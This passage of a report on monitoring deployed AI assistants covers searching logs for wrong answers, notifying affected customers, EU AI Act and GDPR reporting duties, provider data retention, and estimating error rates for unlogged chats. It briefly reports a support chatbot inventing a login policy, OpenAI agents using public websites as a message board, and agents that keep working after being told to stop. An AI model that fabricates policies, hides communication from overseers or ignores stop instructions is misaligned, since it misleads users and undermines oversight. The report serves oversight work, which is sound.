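The 16,000 figure counts outputs, so the number of people who received the error may be different. If 4,000 of those outputs went to customers who had already received the same answer, 12,000 people have it. Copies increase the number of people reached, but the formula doesn't count those extra people. A support worker who saves one wrong answer as a reply template can send it to hundreds more customers without using the assistant again. Copies matter even more for insecure code, because one developer can paste a vulnerable function into a product that thousands of companies install.

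### The first few hours

The first report may be a false alarm, so someone who knows the rules should compare the logged answer with the rule in force when the assistant gave it. Asking the assistant the same question again can show that it is still making the error, but one correct reply doesn't prove that it has stopped.

Severity depends on how many people received the error, how much it can hurt each of them, and whether a correction can still prevent the harm. A few leaked addresses may need a faster response than thousands of wrong colour names. Under a 30-day return limit, a customer who bought a table 20 days ago still has ten days to return it, but one who bought it 40 days ago has missed the limit and needs a remedy instead of a correction.

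The next step is to stop the error, even if nobody yet knows the cause. The chain could answer every question about returns with a fixed text that gives the current rule. This is safer than only replacing the old help page, because the wrong answer may also be coming from a stored reply or the prompt. If the error can't be confined to one topic, the chain may have to go back to an earlier version or switch the assistant off. It should also halt any pending actions based on the error, such as return labels that an agent is about to print.

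Before anyone starts the repair, an engineer should suspend scheduled deletions and copy the affected logs, the old page, the prompt and the settings. Otherwise the repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong and who was affected.

### Searching the logs for the same error

The assistant will have worded the same mistake in many different ways. The table shows what happens if the chain searches its log for "60 days".

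| Logged answer | Found by the search? | Same error? |
|---|---|---|
| "You can return it within 60 days" (10 September) | Yes | Yes |
| "You have two months to send it back" (10 September) | No | Yes |
| "Yes, you can still return it", to someone who bought a lamp 40 days earlier | No | Yes |
| "The limit is now 30 days, not 60 days" | Yes | No |
| "Made-to-order sofas arrive in about 60 days" | Yes | No |
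| "You can return it within 60 days" (20 August) | Yes | No, the old rule still applied |

A search by meaning would find "two months", but it would also return many correct answers, because "you have 30 days" and "you have 60 days" are on the same topic. The answer about the lamp contains no time limit, so a checker needs the purchase date from the order lookup as well as the text to recognise it as wrong.

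A better method is to collect candidates broadly and then have a grader check only whether each answer told the customer that a return was possible after the limit in force that day. Even an accurate grader will produce many false matches if it reads the whole log. Over 16 days the chain's assistant gave 3.2 million answers, of which 16,000 were wrong. A grader that recognised 90% of the wrong answers and mistakenly matched 1% of the others would return 14,400 correct matches and 31,840 false ones.

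| | Whole log | Only answers that drew on the old page |
|---|---|---|
| Answers searched | 3,200,000 | 40,000 |
| Correct matches | 14,400 | 14,400 |
| False matches | 31,840 | 240 |
| Precision | 31% | 98% |
| Wrong answers missed | 1,600 | 1,600 |

The second column assumes that all 16,000 errors came from the old page and that the log records which page each answer used. These answers are all about returns, so they are harder to tell apart, but precision would still be 92% if the grader mistakenly matched 5% of the correct ones. Narrowing the search risks missing errors from other sources. For instance, the assistant may have repeated "60 days" from earlier in a conversation without looking up the page again.

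Reviewers should also read a random sample of the answers that didn't match. In the narrower search, a sample of 300 would contain about 19 missed errors, enough to show that the search needs improving and to suggest other wordings to search for. In the search of the whole log, a sample of 300 would probably contain none, even though that search missed just as many errors.

How strict the search should be depends on the message. A reminder of the current return rule does little harm to someone who already had it right, so the chain could skip the grader and send it to everyone who received any of the 40,000 answers. Telling people that their address has leaked when it hasn't would alarm them needlessly, so those matches need an individual check.

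### Telling the recipients

The recipient identifier in each log record identifies a customer account, but some people will have used the assistant without logging in, and others share an account. Each step of the correction misses some recipients. If the search finds 90% of the 12,000 recipients, the chain has contact details for 80% of those, and 60% of the people contacted open the message, only about 5,200 people (43%) will see the correction. A notice on the returns page and in the chat window can reach some of the rest, and the chain can phone the customers with the most to lose.

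The message should repeat what the assistant told the customers, give the correct rule, and explain what to do and by when. A notice that "our returns information has been updated" would not tell them that the answer they got was wrong. The chain could also honour the 60-day promise for anyone who received it. A customer the search missed could then still get a refund by showing the chat at the counter.

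When an assistant leaks personal data, the main person to inform is the one whose data it revealed, who was probably not in the chat. The deployer can also ask the recipient to delete the data. When an assistant produces vulnerable code, the developers who received it need to know how to find and repair the flaw. A detailed public notice could also help attackers, so the deployer may want to contact known recipients first.

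### Repairing the cause and testing for it

Replacing the old page removes the immediate cause, but the chain of causes should also include the reason nobody removed it on 1 September. If no one is responsible for withdrawing old copies, the next rule change will produce the same error.

The chain then adds the original question to the test set, along with the different wordings from the log search and a case like the lamp, where the correct answer depends on a purchase date. Wu found that such checks, written after an incident, could block most repeats. The chain should run them before letting the assistant answer questions about returns again, then repeat the log search for a couple of weeks in case the repair was incomplete.

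### Who decides, and by when

Rao and colleagues describe a lack of guidance on responding to incidents, quoting one participant in the NIST workshops who said it was often unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". They don't count how many organisations have no plan. Another participant, quoted in a passage on the need to explain a system's behaviour, asked whether there was any way to backtrack if harm arises. Participants were also unsure where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

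A plan can be short. The chain's might look like this, with times counted from the first credible report:

| Step | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the error | A returns specialist on duty | 2 hours |
| Judge its severity | The same specialist, from written levels | 2 hours |
| Stop or restrict the feature | The engineer on duty | 3 hours |
| Preserve the records | The engineer on duty | 3 hours |
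| Search the logs | A data analyst, with the specialist | 1 day |
| Identify the recipients | The head of customer service and the privacy officer | 2 days |
| Notify them | The head of customer service | 2 days, sooner if they can still avoid the harm |
| Repair the cause | The owner of the help pages | 2 days |
| Add the case to the test set | The assistant's product manager | Before the feature returns |

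The engineer needs authority to restrict the feature without waiting for a manager. A day's delay adds 1,000 wrong answers, whereas blocking return questions unnecessarily makes replies less helpful for an afternoon. Notifying customers is more awkward because it costs money and embarrasses the team that runs the assistant, so the chain should set the threshold for it in advance and give the decision to someone outside that team. If the error involves personal data, the privacy officer needs to hear about it within hours, because a legal deadline may already be running.

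### Two errors that outlasted their discovery or spread quickly

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners follow the city's rules. In late March 2024, reporters published evidence that it was advising owners to break the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot's errors included telling employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and telling shops they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

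The city left the chatbot running. Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports that Eric Adams, the mayor at the time, defended this while admitting that the answers were "wrong in some areas". The city added a more prominent warning not to treat the answers as legal advice, but THE CITY (2024) found that the chatbot was still encouraging illegal behaviour days after the first report. Administrators later improved some answers and seem to have limited the questions it would take. A new administration had shut it down by 4 February 2026, after a member of the new mayor's transition team read the coverage and suggested closing it to save money.

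In the chain's example, most of the wrong answers came before detection. New York's chatbot ran for about five months before the exposé and 22 months after it, so faster detection alone would have done little. The number of wrong answers is unknown, and the error rate may have fallen after the partial fixes. The new warnings reached only people who visited the page later. The Markup mentions no attempt to contact business owners who had already received illegal advice.

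Cursor, a coding tool, had a much shorter incident in April 2025. Customers who switched between devices were logged out, and some asked support why. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that a reply signed "Sam" called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The reply came from a chatbot, and the policy didn't exist. According to eWeek, the message also described the policy's one-device limit as a security feature, which made the invented policy sound deliberate.

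A user posted about the problem on Reddit and Hacker News, so developers who had never written to support heard about the supposed policy. Some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. A cofounder then corrected the error on Reddit, apologised, and said the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts. A public correction made sense because the error had spread publicly, but customers who had received the email and didn't read Reddit could easily have missed it. Goldman doesn't report any direct message to the recipients.

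| | New York City's chatbot | Cursor's support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| First wrong output | Possibly at launch, October 2023 | Date unknown, no later than mid-April 2025 |
| Discovery | By late March 2024 | Mid-April 2025 |
| Who found it | Reporters | Customers |
| Correction | Partial fixes from 2024, shutdown by 4 February 2026 | Public correction by 19 April 2025 |
| Notice to recipients | None reported, only warnings to later visitors | A public post, no direct message reported |

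### Reporting serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. A serious incident is a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- A person's death or serious harm to someone's health.
- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
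- A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.
- Serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the outer limits, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware:

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
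|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. A hurried change to the prompt could break this rule, which is another reason to restrict the feature and copy the records first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it must file the report itself (Hennis, 2026, *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*).

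Like Article 72, Article 73 formally applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but it depends on the postponed rules for high-risk systems. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, therefore gives the same start dates as for the logging duties, December 2027 and August 2028. Probably almost no provider has to report under Article 73 yet. Under the July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, reports about systems that the AI Office supervises go to that office instead of national authorities.

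Article 55 of the Act already places a separate duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. This duty doesn't apply to the furniture chain, though it may apply to the chain's supplier.

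The threshold is high even for these developers. On 5 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had written to several public websites, including a disused German-language wiki, and used them as a message board. OpenAI said it needed to expand its disclosure practices and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Hennis argues that the episode was not a serious incident, because nobody was hurt and a few posts on a disused wiki do not amount to serious harm to property. No regulator has ruled on this, but the argument fits the wording of the Act.

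### Notifying people of a personal-data breach

The GDPR applies to any organisation that handles personal data within its scope, whether or not its AI system is high-risk. A breach includes a security failure that discloses personal data to someone not authorised to see it, so an assistant that shows one customer's address to another has usually caused a breach.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the organisation responsible for the data must tell the data-protection authority if the breach is likely to put people at risk, and tell the affected people if that risk is likely to be high. One customer's address appearing in a stranger's chat may not reach the higher threshold, but it probably would if that customer was hiding from a violent former partner. The organisation must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, and the affected people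 without undue delay. A leak from three months ago can therefore still require a report this week if the organisation has only just discovered it.

These rules may soon become less strict. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring a report to the authority only when the risk is high. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so the 72-hour limit and the lower threshold still apply.

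### Wrong outputs that neither duty covers

The table applies both sets of rules to examples from the chain and its suppliers, as if the postponed parts of the AI Act were already in force.

| Wrong output | Report under Article 73? | Breach notice under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
| A high-risk hiring tool illegally rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin | Yes | No, unless it also exposes their data |
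| The assistant shows one customer's address to another | No, the assistant isn't high-risk | Yes, if it is likely to put the customer at risk |
| The assistant gives 12,000 customers the wrong return limit | No | No |
| A coding assistant writes a vulnerable login form that nobody has attacked | No | No |
| An attacker uses that form to copy customer records | No | Yes, by the company that runs the website |
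| A coding assistant recommends a package that doesn't exist | No | No, unless someone installs malware under that name and it exposes personal data |

Most errors by support and coding assistants therefore fall outside both duties, however many people receive them. An invented login policy like Cursor's would too. With insecure code, the legal duty may begin only after an attack, and it falls on the company whose data the attacker took. That company may not know that an AI tool wrote the code, and the tool's deployer may be the only one able to warn it before an attack.

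A deployer may still have to pay for a wrong answer under other laws, as Air Canada did, but a customer has to discover the error before making a claim. The chain has to decide for itself whether to search its logs for an error like the wrong return limit and write to the 12,000 people who received it.

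## What stays unseen when outputs are not logged or reviewed

The furniture chain can write to the customers who received the wrong return limit only because it logged the model's answers to them. A deployer can miss a wrong output because nobody logged it, nobody reviewed the log, or a reviewer mistook the output for correct.

Suppose the furniture shop offers a private chat and doesn't store its text. Customers who choose the private chat receive 30% of the shop's 50,000 daily answers. Reviewers read 500 of the other answers and find 10 wrong.

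| Gap | Answers a day | Can the shop tell who received a known error? | Can it tell how common errors are? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never logged | 15,000 | No | Only within wide limits |
| Logged but never reviewed | 34,500 | Yes, by searching the log | Yes, from a random sample |
| Reviewed and wrongly passed | An unknown number of the 490 | Yes, once somebody learns the right answer | No, the measured rate is too low |

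Logged answers that nobody has read are the easiest to deal with, because a reviewer can go back to them until the shop deletes the log. If answers weren't logged, the shop can't tell when an error in them began, what caused it, or whether a repair worked for the customers who received them. Reading more answers won't help reviewers who are checking them against an old help page.

### How outputs escape the log

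Many companies that handle confidential data have zero-retention contracts, under which a model's supplier keeps no copy of a request or answer after responding. The deployer can still keep its own copy, but it has to arrange this itself. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* says that the platform's log of requests and responses is off by default, and tells customers who want zero retention to leave it off. A deployer that follows this advice and builds no log elsewhere will have no record of its assistant's answers.

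Models that run on users' own machines may leave no record with any company. Anyone can download an open-weight model because its developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training. A participant in the NIST workshops described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract", according to Rao and colleagues. If the developer finds that its model recommends a software package that doesn't exist, it can publish a better version, but it can't find the people still using the old one.

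Staff who use chatbots through personal accounts create a similar gap inside a company. A buyer at the furniture shop might paste a supplier's contract into a personal account and copy the summary into an order. If the summary contains an invented late-delivery penalty, the shop's log won't show where the penalty came from. Workshop participants said that not knowing who uses which systems, including on personal devices, makes monitoring difficult. The shop can check its network for visits to chatbot websites, but this doesn't show what the chatbot wrote, and it misses phones on mobile data.

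A company account can leave a much longer record. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic's compliance records system keeps transcripts of sessions run on users' machines, in apps such as Claude Code, for six years by default. An approved tool is therefore probably more useful than a ban, which some staff would ignore.

Users can also delete the record of an output. OpenAI schedules deleted ChatGPT chats for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations, and its support staff can't restore them (OpenAI, *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*). A temporary chat never enters the user's history unless the user saves it, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the buyer used a temporary chat, even the buyer can't look up the original summary.

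The company that made a model often can't see the product built on it. Microsoft says that when it hosts an OpenAI model for a customer, OpenAI has no access to the prompts and answers. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers don't know how their models are used unless a deployer monitors that use and shares the findings. OpenAI's error rates for ChatGPT therefore leave out the furniture shop's assistant, even if it runs on the same model.

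Deployers lack information too. One workshop participant complained that they could not see what outside applications do with an organisation's data. If the shop buys warehouse software that uses a language model to summarise customer complaints, the software's maker may have the only log of those summaries. The workshops show which gaps practitioners run into, but not how many outputs each one affects.

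### What the main providers keep

The next table summarises the terms for businesses that reach models through an API, a connection between their own software and the provider's. It draws on current pages from OpenAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and on Anthropic's page above together with Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

| Provider | What it normally keeps | How a customer gets zero retention |
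|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Logs for detecting abuse, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | OpenAI has to approve it |
| Anthropic | Prompts and answers, which it deletes within 30 days | By agreement, but with extra conditions for the most capable models |
| Google Cloud | Prompts that look suspicious, for up to 90 days, and all prompts and answers for models it designates "Advanced AI", for up to 30 days | The customer changes several settings and needs approval for some models |
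| Microsoft | A sample of prompts and answers that show signs of abuse, for possible human review | Microsoft has to approve it, and automated checks may continue |

Anthropic says on one page that it deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days by default, and on another that it doesn't retain them by default except for its most capable models. A deployer that needs to know which applies should ask for the terms of its own contract.

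Zero retention also has exceptions. Anthropic may keep conversations for up to two years if its safety systems flag them. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, and some of its features store data even for customers with zero retention. On Google's platform, when a model bases its answers on Google Maps, Google keeps a record for 30 days, and the customer can't turn this off. A zero-retention approval from OpenAI also doesn't apply when the customer uses the same model through Google Cloud.

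The most capable models now come with stricter terms. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden prompt. On Google Cloud, the "Advanced AI" label covers these models and several families of OpenAI models.

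These records don't replace the deployer's own log. The providers keep them to find misuse, and a polite answer that gives the wrong refund rule doesn't look like misuse. By default, Anthropic employees can't read the retained conversations. The records may also be deleted before anyone discovers an error.

### How wrong could the unlogged answers be?

The shop's reviewers found that 2% of logged answers were wrong. If $c$ is the share of answers that the shop logs, $e$ the error rate among those, and $u$ the unknown error rate among the rest, the overall rate is

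$$t = c\,e + (1-c)\,u$$

With $c$ at 70% and $e$ at 2%, the first term is 1.4%. Since $u$ could be anything from 0 to 100%, the second term lies between 0 and 30%. The overall rate is therefore between 1.4% and 31.4%, or between 700 and 15,700 wrong answers a day.

The width of this range is the share of answers that the shop didn't log, so reviewing more of the logged answers can't reduce it and only makes the ends more precise. The 95% interval for 10 errors in 500 answers is about 1% to 3.6%, which widens the range to between 0.7% and 32.5%. Logging 95% of answers instead of 70%, at the same measured error rate of 2%, would narrow the range to between 1.9% and 6.9%.

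Nobody seriously believes that every private answer is wrong, but ruling that out takes an assumption. The table leaves out sampling error.

| Assumption about the unlogged answers | Their error rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 1.4% to 31.4% |
| Wrong at least as often as logged answers | 2% to 100% | 2.0% to 31.4% |
| No worse than the worst logged topic | 0% to 8% | 1.4% to 3.8% |
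| Wrong between half and twice as often | 1% to 4% | 1.7% to 2.6% |
| The same as logged answers on the same topics | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| The same as logged answers overall | 2% | 2.0% |

The last assumption is the most convenient, and it is defensible when chance decided what to log, for example if the software stores a random 70% of answers. It isn't defensible when customers choose whether their chats are logged, because people who want a private chat may ask different questions. It can also fail when records went missing by accident. For instance, if the logging software drops very long conversations, the missing answers may come from the chats in which the assistant got confused.

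Comparing answers on the same topic is more reasonable. Suppose one in seven logged answers is about refunds, and 8% of those are wrong, compared with 1% of the others. Together these give the overall error rate of 2%. The shop doesn't store the text of private chats, but it can store a topic label for each. If half of the private answers are about refunds, their expected error rate is 4.5%. This estimate still assumes that private questions about refunds are no harder than logged ones.

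The 8% limit in the table comes from the same figures. Even if every private question were an ordinary refund question, the error rate among them would only be 8%. The limit does not hold if private chats contain a kind of question that never appears in the log.

#### Asking for consent

The shop can test these assumptions by asking 2,000 randomly chosen private-chat customers for permission to review one answer each. If 400 agree and reviewers find 20 wrong answers, the error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. The shop can then reject the assumption that private answers are wrong only 2% of the time, but only for the customers who agreed.

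Suppose a model gives one answer to each of 2,000 customers, 400 of them agree to have their answers reviewed, and 5% of the reviewed answers are wrong. The error rate among all 2,000 could be anywhere from 1%, if none of the other 1,600 answers is wrong, to 81%, if all of them are. If 1,800 customers had agreed, with the same 5% wrong, the range would be 4.5% to 14.5%. Raising the rate of consent therefore narrows the range much more than inviting more customers would.

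People who consent to a review may also differ from those who refuse. To check, the shop can ask customers whose logged answers reviewers have already judged whether they would agree to a review of a future chat. If the error rates are about the same for those who say yes and those who say no, willingness probably has little to do with errors. The shop doesn't have to read anything new from people who refuse.

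Public collections show how much volunteers' chats can differ from ordinary traffic. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared conversations from Anthropic's chatbot with two such collections. WildChat, which gave people free access to a chatbot in return for permission to publish their conversations, contained many requests for image-generation prompts. The other collection had more users who were testing what the models could do. Coding was common in all three, at 15% to 25% of conversations, so an error rate for code measured on volunteers' chats might apply to ordinary traffic better than an overall error rate would.

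#### Simulated users

The shop can also have a language model simulate a customer chatting with the assistant in private mode, and log everything because no real person is involved. If the shop sends the same 1,000 questions through the private and the ordinary chat, a difference in error rates points to a fault in the private version, such as an old copy of the help pages.

Simulated customers can't show what real ones ask in private. They may also be too easy to serve, because they describe their problem clearly and don't change the subject. The shop can measure this effect in the ordinary chat, where it knows the error rate for real customers. If 0.5% of answers to simulated customers are wrong there, compared with 2% for real ones, the real error rate is four times the simulated one. If the same factor applies in the private chat, a simulated rate of 1% there would suggest a real rate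 of about 4%.

#### Checking an answer before discarding it

Another option is to run a grader on each private answer while it is still in memory, then discard the text and keep only a running count of flags. In the earlier grader example, 5% of answers were flagged, and the grader had a recall of 0.80 and a specificity between 0.95 and 0.99. With those figures, the error rate would be between 0% and 5.1% in private chats and between 1.4% and 2.9% overall.

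That range is far narrower than 1.4% to 31.4%, and the shop stores no conversations. But the shop has to assume that the grader works about as well on private chats as on logged ones, which only a sample of chats from consenting customers could confirm. The count also doesn't help the shop find anyone who received a wrong answer.

### Clio: studying conversations without reading them

Even when a company logs everything, privacy rules and sheer volume prevent its staff from reading most conversations. Anthropic built Clio to learn from them anyway. It works in five steps, shown here with the furniture shop's chats:

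1. Summarise: a model reads each conversation and answers a set question, such as what the user wanted, without private details. One summary might be "asks whether a chair bought 40 days ago can go back".
2. Cluster: software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts summaries with similar numbers in the same group.
3. Remove small groups: the system discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts, because a small group could identify someone.
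4. Describe: a model writes a title and short description for each remaining group, such as "questions about returning furniture", again without private details.
5. Audit: a model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

The system then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad topics to narrow ones, and displays them on a map. Analysts can colour the map by other properties, such as conversation length or the share of requests the model refused.

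To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats with known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. An audit using 5,000 real conversations found no private information in Clio's final descriptions, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) later examined ways to extract private information from summaries of this kind.

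Clio is good at finding patterns that no single conversation reveals. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam. For safety work like this, Anthropic doesn't remove small groups or run the final audit, and it lets a few authorised staff trace the results to accounts.

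Clio can also show where another check fails. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, and compared its average rating in each group with the share that Anthropic's safety filters had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the filters had wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The furniture shop could compare its grader's flags with later support calls on each topic. A topic with many calls and few flags may contain errors that the grader misses.

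#### Why it can't tell whether an answer was true

The 94% measures how well Clio sorts conversations by topic, and an error in an answer usually doesn't change the topic. An answer of "30 days" and an answer of "60 days" would both end up under "questions about returning furniture", because the summaries leave out the detail that was wrong. The summarising model also has no help page to check the answer against, and it can make its own mistakes.

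The shop could ask the model a more specific question, such as which return limit the assistant stated. A large enough group of chats with the answer "60 days" would then stand out. But somebody has to suspect a problem with return limits before asking.

Rare errors disappear when the system removes small groups. Suppose the minimum group size is 50 chats and the shop analyses one chat in 15. An error that occurs in 600 chats would appear in about 40 of the analysed ones, so the system would drop the group. A single leaked address would never appear in the results. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour and can't prove that something is absent.

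Clio also can't analyse conversations that nobody stored. Anthropic's published results exclude all business customers, and even its safety runs exclude certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention contracts. Clio helps with logged conversations that nobody reads, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the unlogged 30% in the shop's example.

### Newer systems for conversations the provider can't keep

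In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to examine the conversations of zero-retention customers. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the conversations stay in storage that the customer controls. Automated systems there look for signs of misuse across related requests, whereas OpenAI's earlier checks for these customers judged each exchange separately. When these systems find signs of misuse, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity.

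Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's system with Anthropic's 30-day rule. In September, Anthropic announced a similar arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which now lets eligible customers use its most capable models with zero retention. The customer can store the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, and automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

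Both systems are designed to find misuse, such as cyberattacks and stolen credentials, and OpenAI also mentions agents that keep working after being told to stop. Neither company describes a check for false answers. In principle, either could use the same design to run a grader over a customer's stored conversations and report only an error rate. For now, a deployer that wants to check its model's answers needs a log that its own reviewers can read.

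### The case against keeping more

A deployer can't promise that only its own reviewers will ever read a log. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI, in a lawsuit by The New York Times, to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had been keeping deleted and temporary chats since mid-May, which angered users who had no part in the lawsuit and thought their chats were gone. OpenAI said the order didn't change whether it used their chats for training.

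Some conversations are highly sensitive. Rao and colleagues cite language models in therapy apps, and the companies that Anthropic consulted mentioned confidential legal material and drug-safety reports, which only certain trained staff may see. Fuller logging could make some answers worse, because people who know that someone may read their conversation might leave out facts that the model needs. They might also not ask at all.

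Where the law doesn't decide how much text to keep, the amount should depend on the use. A log of questions about furniture returns contains little personal information about most customers, and the shop can use it to warn them about an error. The makers of a therapy app might reasonably keep no text and accept knowing less about its error rate. They could still record which version of the app each user had, run a grader on answers before discarding them, and ask for volunteers to share their conversations.

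Deployers can also use privacy as an excuse for not keeping records, which makes it harder for others to confront them with their errors. One workshop participant said that some organisations have reasons to withhold information that is useful to society but unfavourable to them. A deployer that cites privacy but tries none of the less intrusive checks probably has other reasons for not monitoring its outputs.

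### When reviewers can't tell

A complete log doesn't help much if nobody knows the right answers. Rao and colleagues list missing ground truth among the main barriers to monitoring whether a system works as intended, and cite research finding that correct labels are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment.

These problems need different responses. The shop may learn the correct answer about a chair only when the warehouse processes the return, so it can recalculate October's error rate in December. A lawyer may need an hour to check a contract summary, so the shop can have only a few checked. Nobody yet knows the answer to some questions, such as how long a new type of fabric will last, so a reviewer can judge only whether the assistant's reply made that clear.

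Reviewers also need the right expertise. If returns staff review the login form from the coding assistant, they will see that it logs people in and approve it. One workshop participant warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence".

The range of 1.4% to 31.4% assumed that the reviewers' verdicts were correct. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors, the rate among logged answers is 4% instead of 2%, and the range becomes 2.8% to 32.8%. Verdicts of "can't tell" widen the range. If reviewers mark 2% of logged answers as wrong and 6% as "can't tell", the true rate among logged answers could be from 2% to 8%, even if every answer is logged. A deployer that counts the "can't tell" answers as correct without disclosing it will report 2%.

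### How little evidence there is on monitoring tools

There is also little published evidence that monitoring tools work in production. The November 2026 review of machine-learning monitoring by Naveed and colleagues covers 37 academic sources and 57 others, such as practitioners' articles and tool documentation. Of these 94 sources, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool.

| Evaluation | Sources | Share of the 78 |
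|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 | 58% |
| Offline or in a controlled setting | 24 | 31% |
| In live production | 9 | 12% |

Companies often test their products without publishing the results, so a tool without a published evaluation may still work well, but a buyer has no way to know. Offline tests are better than nothing, but they usually start with stored data whose correct labels are known, which deployers tend to lack. They also can't show whether anyone notices an alert and corrects the error.

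The evidence is even weaker for language models. The review covers all kinds of machine learning, so some of the nine live evaluations may have tested older systems such as fraud detectors. For generative AI, Naveed and colleagues found that most of the evidence comes from non-academic sources and vendors' claims.

They also found that tools mostly automate observing a system and detecting problems, while people still do much of the setting up of monitors, investigating alerts and responding. A fair trial would therefore test both the tool and the people who use it. The furniture shop could run a new tool for a month, plant known errors, and record how many the tool flags and how long the shop's staff take to act on them.
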